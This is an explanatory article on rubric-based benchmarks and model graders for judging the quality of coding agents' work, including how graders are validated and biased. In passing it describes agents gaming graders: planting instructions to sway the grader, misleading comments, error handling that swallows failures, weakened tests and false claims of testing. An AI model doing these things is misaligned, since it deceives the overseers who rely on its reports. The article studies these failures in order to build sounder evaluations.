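SWE Atlas uses different types of criteria for each kind of work. When the agent writes tests, the criteria are that the tests cover every requested case, are in the right place, follow the conventions of the whole test suite, and use their module's helper functions. When the agent restructures code, the types of criteria are maintainability, documentation, removal of leftovers, and negative criteria. A negative criterion describes something the agent should not do, such as "Modifies existing test files in the repository", so a "yes" from the grader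 counts against the patch.

According to Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, the "tasteful" solve rate in Senior SWE-Bench depends on statements that a grader can check one at a time, separate checks for bloat and codebase practice, and a comparison with an expert's solution. The comparison can catch a clumsy design that nobody foresaw, but it may also favour patches that resemble the expert's.

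Of these benchmarks, only APEX-SWE has a separate category for robustness. In FrontierCode, a criterion about a missing timeout has to go under correct behaviour or code quality, and sudo L7 spreads error handling over several dimensions. Most of these benchmarks therefore have no separate robustness score for comparing how resilient different models' code is.

### What sudo L7 adds

FrontierCode and APEX-SWE mainly judge what the agent built. sudo L7 judges the agent's conduct as well, including its final report to the user, and in some tasks the right answer is to write no code at all. Its 1,287 criteria carry tags for eight dimensions, and 241 of them have more than one tag. The examples in the last column apply the dimensions to the contact script:

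| Dimension | Criteria with this tag | What a criterion could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 391 | Do the contacts arrive? |
| Engineering craft | 271 | Could the shop maintain the script? |
| Verification | 255 | Did the agent try a contact without an email address? |
| Thought partnership | 182 | Did it ask whether people who had unsubscribed should be copied too? |
| Communication | 160 | Did it explain what happens on a second run? |
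| Practical judgment | 106 | Did it use the new service's own import tool, if there is one? |
| Persistence | 104 | Did it keep going after its first attempt failed? |
| Truthful reporting | 90 | Did it claim to have tested something that it never ran? |

Every criterion also belongs to a category. About 68% cover the work the request needs, and 25% are "dodged bullets", which reward the agent for avoiding a plausible mistake. The remaining 7% are extra credit for going beyond the request.

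All but the extra-credit criteria have one of four severities. "Crux" criteria cover the point of the task, and a task can have at most two of them. Crux and "critical" are the gating severities, meaning that the attempt fails if the agent misses even one such criterion. Missing a "major" criterion may make the work unacceptable, while a "minor" one is worth getting right but rarely affects the outcome. The set has 69 crux, 305 critical, 632 major and 191 minor criteria.

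Surge AI, which makes sudo L7, doesn't publish its real criteria, but Heiner and colleagues wrote an example to show the format. It concerns webhooks, which are automatic messages that one company's server sends to another's when something happens, such as a new order. In the invented request, a user is tired of partners resending failed webhooks and wants the server to answer every webhook with code 200, meaning "OK". The partners would stop retrying, but they would also believe that each message had been processed, so a failed order could be lost permanently.

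To pass, the agent must either make sure that a failed message isn't lost or warn the user that it can be. The criterion is a "dodged bullet" of critical severity, tagged thought partnership and communication. Under its elaboration, several designs pass, including saving each message before answering and setting up an internal queue for retries. An agent that keeps sending error codes for failed messages also passes, although the user asked for the opposite. This is because each criterion covers one thing, and a different criterion would cover whether the agent did as the user asked.

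The request never mentions lost messages, so penalising an agent for losing them may be unfair. OpenAI counted SWE-bench tests as defective when they checked features that the task description left out. sudo L7 deliberately does something similar. So does FrontierCode 2.0, a new version from October 2026, which according to Heiner and colleagues puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the code. The best defence is that a competent engineer can work out some unstated requirements but not others. Anyone who thinks about what code 200 means will see that messages could vanish, but nobody could have guessed that a hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`. Many cases are less clear and depend on the author's opinion.

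### Testing the rubric before using it

Lu and colleagues explain that a rubric is harder to check than a set of tests because it can give two working solutions different scores. A developer can check tests by looking at one solution at a time and asking whether the verdict is right, but checking a rubric also requires asking whether the better solution scores higher.

The rubric writer first records a reason for every criterion. Next, for a "hack report", the writer acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with wrong or unfinished work, and Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for further tricks. The writer also creates a valid solution that differs from the official one to check that the rubric isn't so rigid that it rejects it.

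The contact script shows why this is worthwhile. A lazy programmer could wrap the body of the loop in a `try` and ignore every exception. The script would then meet the criterion that a contact without an email address must not stop the run, but it would also hide nearly everything that goes wrong. An author who tried this would quickly see the need for the criterion on refused contacts, and might extend it to skipped ones.

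Next, the author writes four solutions of different quality, aiming for scores spread between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution and an excellent one get the same score, the rubric needs more criteria or different weights. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and for a random selection of tasks a researcher also solves the problem. Cognition says in its announcement that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than that of the original SWE-Bench Pro, before its October repair. But it also uses the 81% there for errors of both kinds, compared with "other leading benchmarks", so it isn't clear what the number measures.

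SWE Atlas relies more on votes. A task author must supply a reference solution that passes every check, and a separate quality team reviews the task. Three experts then audit it independently, and Scale AI removes any criterion that at least two of them call invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. This should remove idiosyncratic demands, but it is less suited to finding missing criteria, which are easy to overlook when judging an existing list.

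On sudo L7, one of the project's strongest engineers reviews each task and goes back and forth with its author. If they can't agree, a more senior reviewer decides. The team then runs several agents on the task many times to check whether any of them can solve it, whether the rubric covers what agents do, and whether its grades rank the attempts as an engineer would. These runs have a considerable advantage over expert review because real attempts contain mistakes that no author would invent. However, a team can be tempted to fit the rubric to the current models' habits, and the next generation may fail in other ways.

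Kottamasu and colleagues describe checks on the instructions, tests and reference solutions for APEX-SWE's Integration tasks, but they describe no comparable check on its rubrics. This is unfortunate because APEX-SWE is the benchmark with a separate robustness score.

### Rubrics written by agents

Spending forty hours of a maintainer's time on each task is practical for a benchmark of 150 tasks, but not for the many thousands that developers use in training. In January 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues tried having an agent write the rubric instead. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives a description of a bug and a copy of the repository. It searches for and reads the relevant code, then writes a file of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. It must not fix the bug, and it can't see the hidden tests or the human fix.

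Its criteria fall under four headings. The first requires small, local edits, and the second requires everything in the description. The third, integrity, forbids cheating and mess, such as weakened tests or mass renaming. The fourth covers how the program should behave when it runs. A typical rubric has just over 20 criteria and costs about 25 cents.

To test these rubrics, the team had small models write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified and picked the patch with the highest rubric score. With patches from Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the chosen patch passed the hidden tests on 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 65.6% for a perfect one. The best rival method, in which a model judges each patch without a rubric, reached 50.2%. Exploring the repository seems to help somewhat. When the same model wrote rubrics from the description alone, the result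 fell by 1.4 points with Qwen3-Coder's patches, which is within the margin of error, and by 4.0 points with patches from a weaker model.

By these numbers, the rubrics predict test results well, which is useful for choosing patches. But a rubric for production quality is supposed to find what the tests miss. In one example from matplotlib, a Python library for charts, saving a chart with a smaller chart inside it could crash the program. One patch stopped the crash by treating the inner chart as if it had no size, and it passed the hidden tests. But matplotlib would then ignore the inner chart when laying out the saved picture. The patch lost points because the agent's rubric required the inner chart to keep its position and size.

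The team used a sample of 100 tasks to examine patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, mostly because the patch missed the root of the bug or an important edge case. It judged the other 46% not useful, often because the criterion demanded one particular fix, repeated another criterion or contradicted the task. The split is only a rough guide because GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

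The human fixes are a more telling check. Maintainers had merged all of them, but they earned on average only 82% of the available points on Sonnet's rubrics. They tended to lose points under the heading about small, local edits, where the agent often specified too narrowly where the change should go. One criterion for a Django task limits the changes to "lines 1218–1230" of a file. Two criteria in the same rubric require the same check in different words, despite the ban on double counting.

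The agent costs less than an expert and reads the code thoroughly, but it tends to settle on one solution and mark down the others. It also lacks what a maintainer remembers from years of reviews, unless someone wrote it down in the repository. The experiment didn't include rubrics written by people, so how much this matters is still unknown. A hack report and an alternative solution, both of which an agent could produce, would probably catch many of the over-specific criteria.

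The team also lists "style nits" among the useless criteria because they don't affect whether a patch works. This makes sense for a verifier that picks working patches, but FrontierCode's maintainers include style criteria on purpose. Anyone using the agent's rubrics to measure production quality would first have to change its instructions.

### Who builds the benchmarks

Companies built all four of the main benchmarks discussed here, and each company has something to sell:

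| Benchmark | Maker | The maker's business | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | Mercor, with Cognition | Supplying experts to AI developers | The harness and 50 practice tasks |
| SWE Atlas | Scale AI | Training data and evaluations | All tasks, the harness and the grader's instructions |
| sudo L7 | Surge AI | Training data and evaluations | The leaderboard, an invented criterion, and the tasks on request |
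| FrontierCode | Cognition | Devin and its own coding models | An example task |

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI all earn money from expert judgement, so a benchmark on which the best models fall short of experts' standards is good advertising for them. This is particularly true because developers can also use expert rubrics as rewards in training, which Surge AI has already tried. Snorkel AI, another data company, developed Senior SWE-Bench with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026). Cognition's position is more awkward because it helped to write APEX-SWE, on which a preview of its own model, SWE-1.6, came third out of eleven. Three of the Cognition employees who worked on APEX-SWE also worked on FrontierCode, so the two benchmarks aren't fully independent.

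None of this shows that anyone changed a criterion to suit a product. If commercial interest has an effect, it most likely makes rubrics too demanding, since a data company gains little from announcing that models have nothing left to learn from experts. Keeping tasks private is justified because models can't memorise what they have never seen. But privacy also prevents outsiders who suspect that FrontierCode or sudo L7 rejects good patches from looking up the criteria, as anyone can with SWE Atlas.

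## How model graders apply the criteria, and how often they are right

Even a well-written rubric is useful only if the model grader applies its criteria correctly. How much a grader can determine about a patch depends on the evidence it gets, which varies widely between graders.

### What the grader receives and returns

The cheapest design gives the grader only text. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI, 2026) adapts the agent-written rubrics described earlier to compare coding agents on companies' own repositories, where good tests may not exist. An agent first writes the criteria. GPT-5.4 then receives the task description, the patch and the criteria in a single request, and answers yes or no to each criterion. It can't run anything or open other files. Grading a patch costs about half a cent.

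On refactoring tasks, the SWE Atlas grader also reads only the task description and the patch, but it gets one criterion at a time and has to justify each answer. Raghavendra and colleagues instruct it to decide only whether the behaviour in the criterion is present, without judging the patch's quality or whether the behaviour is desirable.

The APEX-SWE grader, Gemini 3 Pro, also receives execution logs, which record what happened when programs ran. Kottamasu and colleagues run it at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, so a value near zero makes repeated gradings more consistent but not more accurate.

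In sudo L7, the grader is an agent, GPT-6 Sol running in Codex. It reads the full transcript of the coding agent's work, inspects the code and can run it. In some tasks it can also open the application in a browser and take screenshots. It has the task author's notes on the repository, which refer to files and lines. For each criterion, it returns "pass", "partial" or "fail" and cites its evidence.

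For 44 of the 60 tasks, Heiner and colleagues also run automatic checks, usually the repository's own tests, and give the output to the grader. A failed test doesn't decide any criterion by itself. The grader can look into why it failed, which is useful when a test requires a function name that wasn't in the request.

| | Faros AI's rubrics | APEX-SWE | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Sol |
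| Evidence | Task description and patch | Patch and execution logs | Transcript, code, test output and the author's notes |
| Can it run the code? | No | No | Yes |

The contact script shows how the extra evidence helps. One criterion required the script's messages to identify every contact that the new service refused. A grader with only the patch can check that the script reads each reply and passes the refused contacts to `log_event`, but it can't see whether `log_event`, which is in another file, cuts off long messages. Logs would show the messages, but only if some run included a refusal. A grader that works as an agent can set up a test service that refuses two contacts, run the script and read the output.

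The sudo L7 grader works in the same isolated environment as the coding agent did, so a dishonest agent could leave something behind to influence the grader. Heiner and colleagues therefore add the rubric only after the agent has stopped, and the grader ignores any instruction files the agent left. They also hide each criterion's severity from the grader, as Gerek and colleagues do with their weights, so that it can't be more lenient on the criteria that matter most.

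### Checks against engineers

The obvious way to check a grader is to have an engineer answer the same criteria and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, though. Suppose that an engineer and a grader each answer "yes" to 90% of criteria. Even if their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

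κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 91% of the criteria and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues compared three graders with humans on 200 verdicts about work by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement with the humans was high, with a κ of 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, so they chose Opus 4.5 for the benchmark. Picking the best of three graders on the same 200 verdicts slightly inflates the winner's score, and Opus 4.5 was partly grading its own work. The sample also mixes test writing and refactoring with written answers to questions about a codebase, so the κ values don't measure how well the grader does on criteria about code structure alone.

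In a comparison of newer models on 1,306 verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed most closely, with a κ of 0.84, while Opus 4.6 had a κ of about 0.74 with each of them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with humans, because models can make the same mistakes.

A grader should also give the same verdict when it grades the same work again. Opus 4.5 graded 30 of the written answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Patches seem somewhat harder to grade consistently. When Gerek and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 400 patches five times, its verdict changed at least once on 4.8% of the criteria. Letting the model reason before answering raised this to 6.9%. It also moved the average score of 107 patches by more than ten points, but the experiment doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

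The sudo L7 study has something that the SWE Atlas study lacks, a second engineer. Two engineers judged attempts at the same five tasks, which came from a wider pool than the 60 in the benchmark. They also chose the better attempt in 15 pairs. Heiner and colleagues then measured how often the second engineer and three candidate graders agreed with the first engineer:

| | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same preferred attempt (15 pairs) |
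|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

The graders did as well as another engineer on individual criteria, but the design probably inflates all four percentages. When the three graders were unanimous, both engineers saw the verdict before confirming or overturning it. People tend to accept an answer they have already been shown, which would make the engineers agree more often with the graders and with each other.

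The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra matched the engineer's preference in 9 of 15 pairs, when a coin would average 7.5. With so few pairs, its true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 84%, so it may be no worse than the others. If the difference is real, a likely explanation is that two attempts at the same task get the same verdict on most criteria, and only a few criteria separate them. A grader that is right 86% of the time can still pick the wrong attempt if its mistakes fall on those few. (Even a low error rate also adds up over a rubric with 22 criteria, the median in sudo L7.)

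GPT-6 Sol, which was not one of the three candidates, grades the actual benchmark. It was chosen after an internal comparison, which included the engineers' labels, found it on par with leading graders at a much lower price. Heiner and colleagues don't publish its agreement figures. For APEX-SWE, Kottamasu and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts and an engineer's, so the accuracy of the robustness scores is unknown.

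### Broad grades, and humans who disagree

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve human grading first. Its benchmark has 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents. It uses eleven broad dimensions, such as readability and robustness, each graded 0, 1 or 2, rather than narrow criteria for each task.

Two developers independently graded the same pieces of work and explained their grades. When they disagreed, the team looked for ambiguities in the grade definitions, revised the definitions and had the developers grade again. A third developer then read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the work and set the reference grade.

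The team turned to the grader only after this. The grader bases its grades on evidence that other agents collect by reading the source code and running the program. At first it received the same instructions as the humans, but its grades didn't match the reference well enough. Over several rounds, the team added details about what evidence to look for and the boundaries between grades, without changing the reference.

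The results on 56 pieces of work vary a lot between dimensions:

| Dimension | κ between the two developers | κ between the grader and the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Requirement implementation | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.06 |

On robustness and readability, the grader did no better than chance. A grader that gives everything the same grade gets a κ of exactly zero. The developers' agreement with each other was hardly better, although the plan was to revise the definitions until they agreed closely. Part of the reason may be that most of the work deserved the same grade, since κ can be low in that case even when raw agreement is high. If so, the scale is of little use for identifying which work is more robust.

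Shi and colleagues emphasise the more favourable finding that the grader agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a piece of work deserves at least a 1, about the same as the developers' 92.9%. This supports using the grader to find unusable work, but not to compare two programs that both run. The figures also come from the calibration study itself, so agreement on new work could be lower.

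To test the grader further, the team turned the problems it reported into instructions and had each coding agent revise its work. Scores rose by 10 points on average. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the score rose from 76.9 to 96.1 with this feedback, but only to 82.6 when the agent just received the original request again. The same grader scored the revisions, so some of the gain may come from changes that suit the grader without improving the code. Other repairs were clearly real. One login service that didn't compile, despite favourable grades for readability, compiled and answered login requests after the feedback.

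### Checks against tests

Engineers' verdicts are expensive, but test results are available for thousands of patches, so researchers can check a grader against those instead. Gerek and colleagues did this with 7,291 patches from fifteen systems' public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, scoring each patch by the weighted share of criteria it met.

Patches that passed the hidden tests scored 84% on average, and those that failed scored 51%. Across the 400 tasks with both kinds of patch, a randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Every passing patch scored above every failing one on about a quarter of these tasks, but the scores were no better than guessing on 9% of them.

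The team had tuned the rubric writer's instructions using test results from 85 tasks, so some of this agreement comes from the tuning. But agreement was slightly higher, at 83.8%, on the tasks not used for tuning. A larger weakness is that the score depends on which rubric the agent writes. When the team generated new rubrics for 100 tasks, the same patch's score changed by about 11 points on average.

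Gerek and colleagues also read cases in which the rubric and the tests disagreed, and found three causes. One is that the tests don't match the task. A Django issue reported a crash when someone entered an out-of-range year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems fixed it by treating the date like any other malformed date. The hidden test requires the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue, so all fifteen patches failed, although nine had a perfect rubric score. In another Django task, a patch passed the tests even though it broke the handling of an explicit sort order, an error the rubric caught.

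A model grader reading code can also miss a defect that stops it from running. A patch for Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, scored 94% because it added the requested feature, even though a malformed line in another function made the code fail as soon as Python tried to load it. A syntax checker would have found the error immediately, and such programs are often a better choice than a model grader for checks that can be done mechanically.

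The remaining disagreements come from mistakes in the rubric or in the grader's verdicts. One Django task asks for a new default permission setting for uploaded files. Four systems made the same effective change and nothing else, but three of their patches scored 76% and the fourth 24%, so at least one set of verdicts must be wrong. Some criteria also require one particular solution. The rubric writer's instructions forbid this, but the human fixes still scored only 81% on average. The cases don't show how common each cause is.

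### Why tests can't validate a quality criterion

All this is useful evidence that the grader can tell working patches from broken ones. It provides very little information about whether the grader can judge timeouts, duplication or naming, because the tests don't measure them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 versions of the contact script, half pass the hidden tests, and 25 scripts in each half set timeouts. A grader that applies the timeout criterion perfectly answers "yes" for 25 passing scripts and 25 failing ones, so it agrees with the tests exactly half the time. A bad grader that ignores the criterion and predicts whether the script works would agree with the tests far more often, but it would be wrong about timeouts in about half the cases. Selecting the grader that agrees more often with the tests would therefore select the bad one.

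The Faros AI rubrics, which keep the four headings described earlier, provide a real example. Scores for integrity alone ranked a passing patch above a failing one only 58% of the time, compared with 76 or 77% for each of the other three. Gerek and colleagues explain that a patch can avoid weakened tests, mass renaming and similar problems without fixing the bug. Neither a low figure nor a high one would therefore show whether the integrity verdicts are right.

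A similar problem affects their most striking result. They ranked the fifteen systems by the average rubric score of each system's failing patches, and the order was almost the same as the order by tests passed (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be identical). Stronger systems may come closer to a solution even when they fail, or their code may just look more professional to the grader. The correlation was equally high among the 2,999 patches that passed none of the tests for the requested change, where test results can't show whether one patch was better than another.

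Validating a quality criterion requires an independent check of whether the code meets it. An engineer can judge the code, or a researcher can remove a safeguard, such as a timeout, from good code and see whether the grader's verdict changes. The second method may work better for robustness, since the two Trace2Eval developers agreed so little on it.

### Preferences that have nothing to do with the code

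A grader may favour work from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's family may simply produce better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality. Same-family preference can also occur when graders use rubrics, according to work by Pombal and colleagues cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

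These studies cover model graders in general, not code quality, but the conflict of interest exists in all the benchmarks here. Gemini 3 Pro graded its own patches on APEX-SWE, Opus 4.5 grades Claude models on SWE Atlas, and GPT-6 Sol grades other OpenAI models on sudo L7. The grader's family did not clearly benefit in any of these cases. Claude models had the best combination of test and rubric scores on APEX-SWE, GPT-5.4 in Codex came first on SWE Atlas, and three Claude models lead sudo L7.

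A small preference could still affect the order further down the ranking. On sudo L7, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only 33.9% to 32.2%. Using graders from several companies would reduce the effect of such a preference but would cost more.

The look of code can also affect a grader's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested six models by replacing variable names with random letters or adding a dummy function at the top. These edits don't change what the program does, so they shouldn't change a verdict on correctness. Reviewing such work in *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) report that redundant code can sway graders. In a quality rubric, whether such edits should change the score depends on the criterion. Random variable names should lower a patch's score for readability but not for how it handles timeouts.

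Zhao and colleagues kept the code the same and changed the grader's instructions. Their graders chose between a good and a bad solution to the same problem, with instructions that contained one of twelve cues, such as a preference for longer answers or a claim that one solution was a refined version. The cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the better solution and often lowered it a lot when they pointed to the worse one. Irrelevant, distracting text lowered a GPT-based grader's accuracy at judging tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other graders were small open models. A benchmark that gives the grader the same neutral instructions for every agent avoids most of these cues, but an agent's patch can contain similar ones.

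Comments can easily make code look better than it is. An agent can write `# retries after a network failure` above a loop that never retries, and a grader that doesn't check the loop may accept the comment as true. Error handling can also be misleading, as with the `try` block that hides every refused contact. The Trace2Eval instructions require the grader to find out what happens after the program catches an error. Even with this instruction, its robustness grades were no better than chance.

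Graders may also score solutions higher when they resemble the human fix. In the Faros AI study, passing patches that resembled the human fix beat failing patches 87% of the time, compared with 76% for passing patches written differently. This could be because the criteria were too specific or because the grader had memorized the original fix. Either way, an agent with an unusual but good design is at a disadvantage.

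### The objection that model grading rarely works

Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, writes that using AI to judge code quality "rarely works". Sebastian works at the software company Earendil on ways to measure sloppy code, including duplication and needless abstraction. According to Sebastian, asking a model to rate code from 1 to 10 is about as good as generating random numbers, and swapping the labels on solutions A and B may change which one a model chooses. Sebastian admits to exaggerating a little and says that larger models do better, but still thinks rubrics are far from getting rid of sloppy code.

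A narrow criterion is probably much easier to judge than overall quality. Two people can look up whether a patch deletes the old `tracingEnabled` method, but they usually can't look up how readable it is on a scale from 0 to 2. The studies above fit this explanation, with a κ of 0.88 between Opus 4.5 and humans on SWE Atlas's yes-or-no criteria and a κ close to zero on Trace2Eval's grades for readability and robustness. Raghavendra and colleagues also attribute the agreement between their graders to narrow, self-contained criteria. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, graders and human judges, so this is not a controlled comparison. A better experiment would have the same grader and the same engineers judge the same patches with both narrow criteria and overall grades.

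Narrow criteria also only partly address the objection, because they move the difficult judgement from the grader to the rubric's author. A model can reliably confirm that the contact script uses `log_event`, but someone must first decide that this matters. If an agent wraps the script in four unnecessary classes and the rubric's author didn't anticipate it, the grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give the script full marks.

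## Checking robustness, style and tests by running programs

A limit on patch length could catch those four unnecessary classes even if nobody had predicted them. Counting lines takes no judgement, and neither do several other checks that benchmarks run alongside the model grader. These checks usually give the same result every time, and a reassuring comment in the code can't change it. But each measures something narrower than the quality people care about.

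### Size limits, build commands and linters

In FrontierCode, the scope check compares the agent's patch with preset limits. These can specify which files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, how many lines it may change, and how much the code may grow. Lu and colleagues sometimes add a model grader, for instance to confirm that a change stays inside one function. For the contact script, the limit could be one new file of at most 120 lines. This would probably rule out the four classes, but it would also reject a well-designed script that needs 130 lines to handle special cases.

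Another FrontierCode check runs a command in the patched repository and passes if the command finishes without an error. For the jsonschema task about warnings, `make configure compile` builds the program, formats the code and applies many lint-like checks. Linting is a form of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Claude Opus 4.8's solution sent only the first line of each warning through the new function, a flaw that no ordinary lint rule covers.

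Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, turned linting into a task of its own. They ran a standard tool for each language (pylint for Python, clang-tidy for C++, PMD for Java) on 28 repositories. They dropped trivial rules, such as those about extra spaces, and kept more serious ones, such as those about overly complex functions. Each of the 415 tasks gives an agent about nine violations to fix. Afterwards, a program runs the tool again over the whole repository, runs the project's tests and computes

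score = (violations fixed − new violations) / original violations

The score can't go below zero, and it is zero if any test fails. An agent that fixes seven of nine violations and creates two new ones gets (7 − 2)/9 = 56%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average in each language, with 61.2% for Python, 35.6% for C++ and 27.3% for Java. Subtracting new violations greatly affects the scores. On Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 96% of the violations and Sonnet only 72%, but Gemini created about 34 new violations for every 100 original ones, compared with about 8 for Sonnet.

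The Java results look odd because all five models seem to have created about five new violations for every original one, although they differ greatly in ability. Sonwane and colleagues attribute this to the fragility of style changes in larger codebases. But if the agents were the cause, the stronger models would probably have created fewer new violations than the weaker ones, so part of the figure may come from how the program matches old violations with new ones.

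Rules can also be wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched pull requests for text patterns that suggest security problems. An early pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that problem about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Even a correct rule is only a proxy for code quality. An agent can satisfy a limit on function length by splitting a long function into `part_one` and `part_two` without improving the code.

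### Testing the agent's tests

Many tasks require the agent to write tests. A grader that only reads these tests can easily think they are good because there are many of them. Running the tests on broken code is more reliable, because a useful test should fail there.

FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the codebase as it was before the agent's change. If the tests pass there, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

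In SWE Atlas's test-writing tasks, the code already works, so Raghavendra and colleagues have to break it to check the agent's tests. The agent submits a list of the tests it added, and a model grader checks that the list is accurate. A program runs those tests on the working code, where they must pass. It then replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing and runs the tests again, and this time they must fail or crash.

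One of the hidden tests for the contact script would fail this check, because it would pass even if the script did nothing. It starts with an empty old service and checks that the new one stays empty. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake on paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. It had to test a function that processes incoming mail, and it chose a case in which every message had already been processed. The function correctly returned 0 and changed nothing, and so did the stub. The reference solution tests cases with visible effects, such as deleting messages, which shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one.

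OmniCode replaces the stub with more realistic mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues collected up to three failed attempts per task from weaker models, and for Python they also had a model plant a bug in the human fix. The agent's tests must pass with the human fix and fail with every wrong patch. The wrong patches make the task much harder. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent's tests succeeded on 25.0% of C++ tasks, but would have succeeded on 43.8% without the wrong patches.

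| Benchmark | The agent's tests must fail on | A weak test that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | The code before the agent's change | Calls a function that the agent has just added, and checks nothing about the result |
| SWE Atlas | A stub that does nothing | Copies one ordinary contact and checks that it arrived |
| OmniCode | Several plausible but wrong patches | Catches the mistakes in those patches and no others |

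### Adapting hidden tests to a solution's names

Good solutions often fail hidden tests because of a name, as in the SWE-bench task whose tests import `get_annotation`. Lu and colleagues built a tool called mutagent to prevent this. A language model reads the agent's solution and edits the hidden tests, or sometimes the application, so that function names and error messages match. For example, if a test calls `copy_contacts` and the agent named its function `sync_contacts`, mutagent can change the call. The tests then run as usual.

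A model's test results can depend heavily on whether it knows the module names. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, had models write whole applications based on 38 open-source projects. On one project, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests when it had to guess the module names and 67% when it knew them. They therefore give every model the names in advance, which is simpler than editing the tests but reveals part of the design.

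The risk with mutagent is that the model edits too much. Suppose that two of 500 contacts fail and a test expects the function to return 498, but the agent's version returns 500, the number of contacts fetched. A careless edit could change the test's expected value to 500 and hide the bug. Lu and colleagues don't publish an error rate for the tool.

### Two ways to handle the same error

Reading code and running it probably differ most on robustness. Each of the two functions below sends one contact to the new service. The rest of the script counts how often `send` returns `True` and reports that count as the number of contacts copied.

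```python
def send(contact):
    """Send one contact, handling all errors safely."""
    try:
        requests.post(NEW_SERVICE, json=contact, timeout=10)
    except Exception:
        log_event("Upload issue, continuing")
    return True
```

```python
def send(contact):
    for pause in (0, 2, 10):
        time.sleep(pause)
        try:
            reply = requests.post(NEW_SERVICE, json=contact, timeout=10)
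        except (requests.ConnectionError, requests.Timeout):
            continue
        if reply.ok:
            return True
        if reply.status_code < 500:
            break
    log_event(f"Not copied: {contact['email']}")
    return False
```

The first version ignores the service's reply and always returns `True`, which hides any errors. The second tries up to three times if the connection fails or the service has an internal fault (a code of 500 or above). It doesn't retry after most other refusals, since repeating a bad request rarely helps, and it names each contact it couldn't copy.

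A criterion such as "handles network errors and logs them" gives both versions full marks. Both have a `try` block, a timeout and a call to `log_event`, and the first even has a comment about safety. A grader that credits these features measures only whether the code looks defensive. To see what the code does, an evaluator can run each version with five contacts and a practice service that misbehaves on purpose:

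| The practice service | The version that swallows errors | The version that retries and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses two contacts | Copies three, reports five and names nobody | Copies three, reports three and names the other two |
| Drops one connection, then recovers | Copies four and reports five | Copies five and reports five |
| Saves one contact but doesn't reply the first time | Copies five and reports five | Copies one contact twice and reports five |

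In the last row, the better version still creates a duplicate when a reply gets lost. The careless version gets this case right by accident. A reader could easily miss the duplicate because retrying looks like good practice.

Error handling can also be excessive. In Python, `except Exception` catches nearly every error, including those caused by the programmer's mistakes. If the agent had misspelled `NEW_SERVICE` in the first version, every upload would have failed, the handler would have suppressed all 500 errors, and the script would have reported 500 contacts copied. Without the `try` block, the script would have crashed on the first contact, and the misspelling would have been easy to find and fix.

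An evaluator can test whether a handler is useless by deleting it and repeating the runs with the faulty service. If the results are no worse, the runs provide no evidence that the handler was needed, although they may not include the fault it was meant to handle.

### Error handling in agents' pull requests

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, looked for this pattern in real code with a scanner built to find code that hides failures. Parris compared 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner flagged overbroad exception handling 263 times in the agents' files, about 40% more than the 185 times in the human files.

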